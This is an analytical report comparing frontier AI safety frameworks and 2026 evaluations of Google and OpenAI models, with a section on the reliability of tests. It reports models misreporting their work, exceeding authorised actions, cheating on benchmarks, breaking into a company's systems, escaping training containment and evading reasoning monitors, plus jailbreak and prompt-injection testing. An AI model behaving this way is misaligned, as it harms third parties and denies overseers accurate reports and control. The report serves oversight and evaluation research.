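The framework leaves the decision to release a model at one of these levels to "the appropriate governance function". It does not specify which committee this is, who sits on it, or whether it can overrule the people responsible for the product. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems.

The newsletter frontierrisk called this section thin in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It judged the new version an improvement overall, particularly for the TCLs and the stricter security level, but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. That seems fair, since Google DeepMind can consult outside experts and governments at several points but gives none of them a vote.

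Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This would not apply if staff considered the model's safeguards adequate, so a government might not hear about a model whose safeguards it would want to check for itself.

### How the framework has changed

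Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 2.0, from February 2025, covers misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

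In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments. It also set out in more detail how it would handle misalignment in models that can accelerate AI research. But when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro under that version, it still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

Version 3.1 merged misalignment with ML R&D and gave stealth and situational awareness their own level. It also introduced the TCL for CBRN weapons, raised the recommended security for the three misuse domains to level 2+, and added the short section on governance. Google announced these changes in an update to its September 2025 blog post. frontierrisk noted that version 3.1 was the only version without a press release.

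### The results for Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, and its safety report came out in October. The report is 217 pages long and the model card is 14, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by the blogger thezvi. In the report's summary, which thezvi quotes, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons (the latter because of biological information) and the TCL for stealth.

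The wording matters because the framework requires a safety case when a model has *reached* a CCL. Google said it could not rule out that the model was approaching one, not that the model had reached it. Google took the cautious course and added safeguards, but the summary's sentence does not make clear whether it thought a safety case was required.

In biology, the concern is information that could help somebody cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the CCL and the TCL, describes further tests with fixed questions, and includes a section on independent external testing. It also examines whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and whether it was sandbagging.

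**Cyberattacks.** The cyber chapter also has a section on outside testing. Google released several security scores alongside the framework assessment. Argon tied for first place with 68% on CWE-bench v1, a test of fixing security vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). In a test by Wiz, a cloud security platform, Argon probed live web systems without seeing their source code. It beat an earlier Gemini cyber model at finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they were real. Google owns Wiz, so this test is not independent.

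**Harmful manipulation.** The summary does not list harmful manipulation among the levels that Google DeepMind could not rule out. Yet the report has about eleven pages assessing Argon against the manipulation level and about two on the cyber level. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit thezvi's complaint that the report often focuses on the wrong details and gives scores that readers cannot interpret.

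**ML R&D.** Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. These findings put Argon below both ML R&D levels, because one requires substantially faster progress and the other requires full automation of a team's work.

**Stealth** shows the clearest change from the 2025 research, when no tested model had worrying abilities. Argon normally writes out its reasoning in a form people can read, and Google runs monitors that check this reasoning and the model's actions. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat the monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but then does worse on hard tasks. So the monitors should work best where hiding its reasoning would most reduce the model's performance. Google also avoids using the monitors' output in training, because a model trained to satisfy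 a monitor might learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour.

The report also covers everyday safety. Argon made things up less than a third as often as an earlier model and generally resisted prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads. But thezvi found that Google switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the point of comparison, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest example was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Switching comparisons makes the overall improvement look more consistent than it may be, even if each score is accurate.

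### One case: from a cyberattack to a release

Suppose a criminal group with moderate skills wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. It has to find a weak point in the network, build or adapt software to exploit it, use that software, and avoid detection. Threat modellers work out which of these stages now holds such groups back, and how much a capable model would help.

Testers then turn the stages into tasks that a model can attempt safely. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, describes uplift tests based on Rodriguez and colleagues' work. The tests use eight challenges to measure four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security (not getting caught). The models can run commands and Python code. A model that is good at reconnaissance but leaves obvious traces might help a defender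 more than a criminal, so a single average across the skills could be misleading.

The testers compare the results with the alert threshold and consider how much better the model might do with more computing power or better software around it. They could not rule out that Argon was approaching the cyber level. The company then had to show that its safeguards would keep the ability away from groups like the one in the scenario.

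Google protects Argon with several safeguards. It trained the model with safety in mind, and while people use the model, programs called classifiers label text as harmful or harmless. Google also checks the model's internal activity and written reasoning. After release, staff watch for deliberate misuse and can act against the accounts involved. If one safeguard misses a ransomware gang, another may catch it, although a method that fools one text classifier may well fool another.

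Google DeepMind tests these misuse safeguards with coverage evaluations, which measure how much of the range of dangerous uses the safeguards cover, and robustness tests, which measure how well they withstand jailbreaks. The company also rates how severe a jailbreak is. A simple count of successful jailbreaks would treat one that extracts a single outdated piece of attack code as equal to a more serious one that turns off every safeguard. According to Help Net Security, internal and external red teams also tested the cyber safeguards.

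The governance function then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for whom. Google released Argon in stages, starting with trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. It also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. About two weeks later it opened the model to developers, businesses and subscribers around the world (Hindustan Times, *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*). On 13 October it published a blog post about its approach, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

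Google said that in the early stage it would give the defenders and its own internal teams a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails, because defenders need to find and test the same weaknesses that attackers do. A safety argument for this version therefore has to rest on Google choosing the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure. The framework can count a small, private release as lower risk, which is reasonable, but one stolen account could give the ransomware gang a model without the protections that the red teams tested.

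The framework allows staff to skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. A staged release like Argon's therefore does not by itself prove that the full assessment came first.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced a newer model on 28 October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it the company's strongest model and described its cybersecurity abilities as state-of-the-art. This model, too, goes first to a group of cyber defenders.

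Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports Carbon's scores on three cyber benchmarks, which Google ran without guardrails. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether it can tell if attackers could exploit them. It scored 71.0% on CWE-bench, which tests whether it can fix them. Removing the guardrails is the right choice for measuring ability, but the scores don't show whether Carbon has reached the cyber critical capability level (CCL), because that threshold depends on the expected harm and finding a flaw is a step towards both repairing it and attacking it.

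Google also reported better behaviour. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Carbon tried to cheat 0.4% of the time and never succeeded. It resisted every attack in a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, where 0.7% of attacks had worked on Argon. When Carbon worked on code with Google's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour that went against instructions fell by almost 80%.

The fall in alerts is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were before. The model may misbehave less, or the monitors may detect less of its misbehavior. The second explanation is worth ruling out because Argon can evade monitoring. The prompt injection result is easier to assess because it comes from an outside company's benchmark, although a perfect score covers only the attacks in that benchmark.

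### What an outsider can verify

Anyone can compare the Argon report with the framework to check that Google DeepMind covered every domain and reported on its levels. The report also includes independent external testing for all three kinds of misuse. The outside testers can confirm or dispute Google's account of their work if their agreements with the company let them speak.

Researchers can also test the safeguards on the public version of Argon. A jailbreak that produces usable attack code shows that a safeguard fails, whatever the report concluded. Researchers can rerun a public benchmark too, but a score that Google obtained without guardrails will be difficult to match on a version that has them. The defenders who have Argon without guardrails can reproduce such a score much more easily.

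Outsiders have far less information about the steps in between. They cannot tell from a score how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. They also cannot inspect the internal work behind the finding that Argon has not significantly accelerated AI research, so for now they have to rely on Google's account.

The framework does not require Google DeepMind to publish its alert thresholds or safety cases, or to disclose whether the governance function has ever refused or delayed a release. It also does not require the company to publish a report before each release, and Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, as Fortune (2025) reported.

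## How do other developers' tests differ?

OpenAI and Anthropic test for many of the same dangers as Google DeepMind, but they set different thresholds and attach different consequences to crossing them. In 2026, OpenAI's tests led it to delay and restrict GPT-6 Astra and not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has had a frontier safety framework since December 2023. The current text is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, and in November it still classified its models by the same categories and levels. A companion document, its *Frontier Governance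 Framework*, covers what California and EU law require.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is far above the threshold in California's SB 53, so a model could create a catastrophic risk under the act and still be below OpenAI's thresholds. But OpenAI at least gives numbers, unlike Google DeepMind.

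OpenAI's framework has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and handles it through its usage rules, whereas Google DeepMind has a capability level for harmful manipulation. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a "research category" in OpenAI's framework, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

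Each tracked category has a High level and a Critical level. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the work without a person.

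In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The Critical level requires the model to do one of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal

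A model is rated High for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it could fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

OpenAI requires stronger security for a model that reaches High in any category. If that category is biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model externally. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before staff use it on a large scale inside the company. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

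OpenAI had not specified them when it published version 2. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out this gap and noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. But elsewhere OpenAI planned to require a report on misalignment safeguards for High models that can carry out long operations without direction. Still, the main table requires only better security for a model that is High in self-improvement, which seems too little for a model that helps build its successors.

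To determine a model's level, OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, staff can order "deep dives", such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffold, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

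The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. It judges which thresholds the model has crossed and whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. This process is more specific than Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function", but it still leaves the decision with people responsible for the company's success. There is also some doubt about who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report.

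Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI may consider what competitors have released. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The announcement makes it easier for outsiders to see when OpenAI uses this exception.

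### How OpenAI came to class Astra as Critical

According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI had treated its previous models, the GPT-5.6 family, as High in cybersecurity and biology. In early August 2026 it tested an unreleased model called Astra and saw a large jump in capability. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

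OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure from July, when agents taking the ExploitGym cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment during training. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work.

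OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains how further tests settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. But a model may have seen known vulnerabilities in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Outsiders had learned of these flaws only between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack.

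Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several new flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

These results are strong evidence of dangerous ability, but they don't match the definition exactly. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the published account does not cover every severity level. OpenAI therefore seems to have judged the threshold by the evidence as a whole, which its framework allows. That was the safer way to err, although another company could have kept the model at High based on the same results.

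The finding led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It tested them against both misuse by criminals and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring.

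For the second danger, staff imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and Astra could still fail in a new way.

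OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes outside alignment evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research.

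The Critical finding slowed Astra's development but did not stop it. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally classified Astra as Critical. It used a blog post to describe the safeguards it considered necessary, though in version 2 of the framework it had said it expected to update the framework itself before any model reached that level.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

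On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within what it was authorised to do and how it described its work to users.

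Both complaints concern the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. The High and Critical levels measure capabilities, so none of them would have caught the problem. The case is therefore good evidence that alignment evaluations can decide a release, even without a numerical threshold. Outsiders cannot tell from the explanation how far short the model fell, or whether a slightly better one would have passed.

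OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, seven weeks later. Their system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. That sounds close to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The new models may have had a milder form of it, but without a published limit, readers can't check.

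### The results for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, rated both models, Sol and Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It also rated Astra, but not Sol, High in self-improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with that rating.

**Cybersecurity.** In an internal test on recent V8 and Chrome flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Although GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's highest level, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved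 the 15 hardest challenges.

The outside testers also disagreed on how much had changed. UK AISI placed the new Astra at the frontier for cyber ability, but Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions anyway, which made both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

**Biology.** OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, and scores on the tests for the High level fell slightly. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects the model held back in some tests, though differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology by working through four representative scenarios.

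**Self-improvement.** OpenAI used five tests of research engineering. The model had to:

- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed
- write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an existing model within a fixed budget
- build models for past machine learning competitions

These are reasonable samples of an engineer's work, but the High level is about the effect on every researcher in the company. A model might do well on all five but help much less on a messy project with no clear score, so evidence from internal use matters here as well.

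OpenAI did more than the framework's minimum for this category. Before it expanded Astra's internal use, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems, and built a central system called Control Room that can stop the model's tasks. According to the system card, staff worry that a model could alter test results or hide a weakness in research software, and that the damage might look like ordinary work until it had affected later models.

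### Testing during training

Most of the tests described so far take place when a model is nearly finished. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and the model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Google DeepMind also requires safety cases before some internal uses, but OpenAI's rule applies earlier, while the model is still being trained.

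A safety case made during training cannot rest mainly on the model's good behaviour, because further training may change that behaviour. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, reach the internet, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

An incident on 20 September shows why the barrier needs testing. A model in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Control Room can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or monitoring program must first notice the problem.

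### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause. The new policy is built around periodic risk reports, in which Anthropic explains what its models can do, how they could contribute to a catastrophe, and why it considers its protections adequate. Unlike system cards, which each cover a single launch, these reports can cover dangers that grow between launches, for example as staff come to rely on a model for more of their research.

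The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns capable teams with expert support working on novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology divide the danger in much the same way.

For AI research, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so that two years' worth of advances take one year. No single benchmark can measure this. Progress may also speed up because a company hires more people or buys more chips, and staff have to separate those causes from the model's contribution. A model that writes most of a company's code might still not double the pace if the slow part of the work is waiting for experiments to finish.

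### What the other frameworks share, and what they leave out

METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, compared the published policies of twelve developers in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most policies set capability thresholds, require stricter protection of model weights as abilities grow, and describe conditions for halting deployment or development. Developers also commonly promise to draw out a model's full ability in testing. The domains the policies most commonly cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

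Microsoft and Amazon both published frameworks in February 2025. Both covered CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft's also covered advanced autonomy, while Amazon's covered automated AI research. Meta's framework from the same month covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so it had no threshold for a model that escapes control or speeds up AI research. But it required Meta to stop development in the most serious cases. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose its five criteria for tracked categories.

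xAI took a different approach in August 2025. One of its limits was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, which measures how well the safeguards work. Such a limit is easy to check, but it does not become stricter as the model grows more capable, and one answer in 20 from a very capable model could do more harm than many from a weak one.

None of the twelve policies METR reviewed came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu.ai, although Zhipu.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. Two other Chinese organizations, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, did publish a risk management framework in July 2025. The lack of company frameworks matters because leading Chinese developers often release their models' weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so developers have to test its underlying ability before release.

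| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domains** | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Include chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; ML R&D and misalignment |
| **Thresholds** | High and Critical in each category | CB-1 and CB-2; a sustained doubling of research speed | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in two domains |
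| **Timing of tests** | Before release, and now a safety review before each stage from training onwards | At release, with periodic risk reports | Before first external release; earlier for some internal uses of models at the ML R&D levels |
| **Outside testing** | When OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Outside review of some risk reports | Outside experts if needed; the Argon report includes independent tests |
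| **Publication** | Results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | System cards and risk reports | Model cards and safety reports, with no duty to publish before release |

### Why two companies can class the same ability differently

Suppose AI tools triple the pace of research at a company for a whole year. That would meet Anthropic's threshold of a sustained doubling. It would fall short of OpenAI's speed threshold for Critical, which is about five times the 2024 pace, although a model could still reach Critical by working as a superhuman research scientist. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether triple speed counts as "substantially faster" than in the past.

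Test results also depend on the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to a would-be bioterrorist against the tools available in 2021, so the spread of other chatbots since then does not make its own model seem safer. A company that gave its control group today's chatbots would find less uplift from an identical model, and could truthfully report a lower risk. OpenAI's baseline suits measuring how much danger AI has added in total, while a baseline that includes today's chatbots is better for judging how much one more release would add.

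Companies also differ in how they handle doubt. Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was "approaching" its cyber level. OpenAI used similar words about Astra on 7 August, then ran more tests and declared 25 days later that the model had reached Critical. The two labels may differ partly because the models do, but they also differ because Google DeepMind defines its level by how much harm it expects, while OpenAI defines its level by which targets the model can break into.

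## How far can the results be trusted?

Two developers that agree on every threshold could still disagree about a model, because the scores they compare with those thresholds can be wrong. Testers may fail to draw out the model's full ability, or the model may already have seen the questions. The test may be too easy, the sample too small, or the task too different from the harm people are worried about. In 2026, some tests were also dangerous themselves, because the models being tested reached real organisations' systems.

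### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation can have a large effect on results. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found as early as 2024 that on some tasks for AI agents, changing how testers drew out a model's ability made much more difference than switching to another version of the model. A chart comparing models tested in different ways may therefore mostly show differences in testing.

More recently, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested how the computing budget affects scores, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Newer models gain disproportionately from a larger budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A developer that tests new models with the same budget it used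 for older ones could therefore underestimate how much they have improved.

More computing does not always help, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, describes a "Model E" that hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Yet a much bigger token budget barely improved its success rate. AISI says this was the usual pattern until recently, because many models got stuck early and extra budget mostly added cost. Testers have to check whether a bigger budget helps the model they are testing.

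*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on offensive AI, proposes that developers publish capability results as lower bounds on what a model can do and disclose how they obtained them. But a developer that declares a model safely below a threshold needs an upper bound, and testers can infer one from the model's failures only by making strong assumptions. The paper accepts that restricting access is a rational hedge against abilities that others may draw out later. Developers who release their weights lose that option, so the paper proposes that they try to draw out such abilities before release.

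### Questions that models have seen

Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, usually makes the model look more capable than it is, because it may repeat a memorized answer instead of working one out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that Bengio and colleagues count contamination among the reasons test results differ from real-world performance.

Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training, is a bigger problem in tests of safeguards than in tests for dangerous abilities. An inflated score for dangerous abilities may only cause unnecessary caution. But a model trained on a published list of harmful requests might refuse everything on the list and still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Contamination can also exaggerate progress, since newer models have had more chances to see an old test.

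One remedy is to write questions after the training data was collected, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on recent Chrome flaws. Another is to keep the questions from developers. Fresh questions don't stay useful for long, because the next model may train on them.

Models can also find answers during a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents involved already had the correct answers to their ExploitGym tasks through cheating, because public code made the answers easy to work out. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Keeping questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this, so evaluators also have to read the records of what an agent did.

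*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that one coding agent may fail because of a typo and another because it deleted a whole branch of a project, yet both get the same score. Reading thousands of long logs is slow, so AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely.

### Tests that models have outgrown

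A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. It can still show that a new model has the ability being tested, but not how far the model exceeds the level the test can measure, or which of two strong models is more dangerous. A developer that set its alert threshold on such a test would get the same warning for every new model.

Cyber tests have quickly become outdated. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could do tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years. AISI says Irregular has recorded a similar jump, from almost no successes on its hard tasks to roughly 60%.

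Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but the people who write them may not know whether every task can be solved. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the July incident. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, and a reader might mistake the missing 22% for a limit on its ability. Impossible tasks can also encourage risky behaviour. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

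### What ten failures can prove

Many tests involve few attempts, because expert time and computing are expensive. A model with a 26% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt would still fail 10 times in a row about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

This is a one-sided 95% bound. If the model's true success rate were above 26%, a run of 10 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A rate of 20% would be quite compatible with the result. More attempts bring the bound down:

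| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, so making ten times as many attempts cuts the bound to about a tenth.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. At a 3% success rate, an attacker has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 100. A criminal can attack many websites and fail at most of them, while someone with enough material for a single laboratory experiment has only one attempt.

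The same arithmetic applies to good behaviour. OpenAI reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in its new test, but this means little without the number of runs. If OpenAI ran the test 50 times, the result would still be compatible with an attack in almost 6% of runs.

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks do not count as 100 independent attempts, because the model may always fail some tasks and often solve others. AISI's statistical method HiBayES accounts for this grouping. Another AISI tool, optstop, keeps a test running where the estimate is still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise enough, which is a better use of money than running every task the same number of times.

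Test scores also depend on how testers count successes. AISI says in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that pass rates are the main statistics it reports from pre-deployment tests. A common version, Pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt would score about 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten. Both figures are correct, but the higher one assumes an attacker who can try ten times.

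### Tests that stand in for real harm

Even a precise score can measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that when test tasks are only weakly linked to the ability they are supposed to measure, the results can lead to poorly supported claims and misguided policy. It also offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

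A checklist can expose a weak link, but it can't show how much harm a given score implies. For biology, the best way to find out is a laboratory uplift study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They describe the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and a safety course but no instructions for the tasks. The people who assessed the samples did not know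 which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the group with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The other results were more favourable to the models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members succeeded at each of the intermediate steps the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. The researchers also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. This analysis was not planned before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

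The trial shows that a model's success on biology benchmarks can overstate how much it helps beginners. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may lack the knowledge to notice these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate techniques that are hard to describe.

The trial was too small, given the low success rates it found, to rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. At the actual, lower rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, using a one-sided 5% test.

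The trial also can't show how much a late-2026 model would help. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it finished, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, people may have become better at using them, and better software may guide a beginner through the work. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

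Repeating the trial with newer models and more people would be the most useful next step. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the first trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. Registering the main measure in advance also made it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

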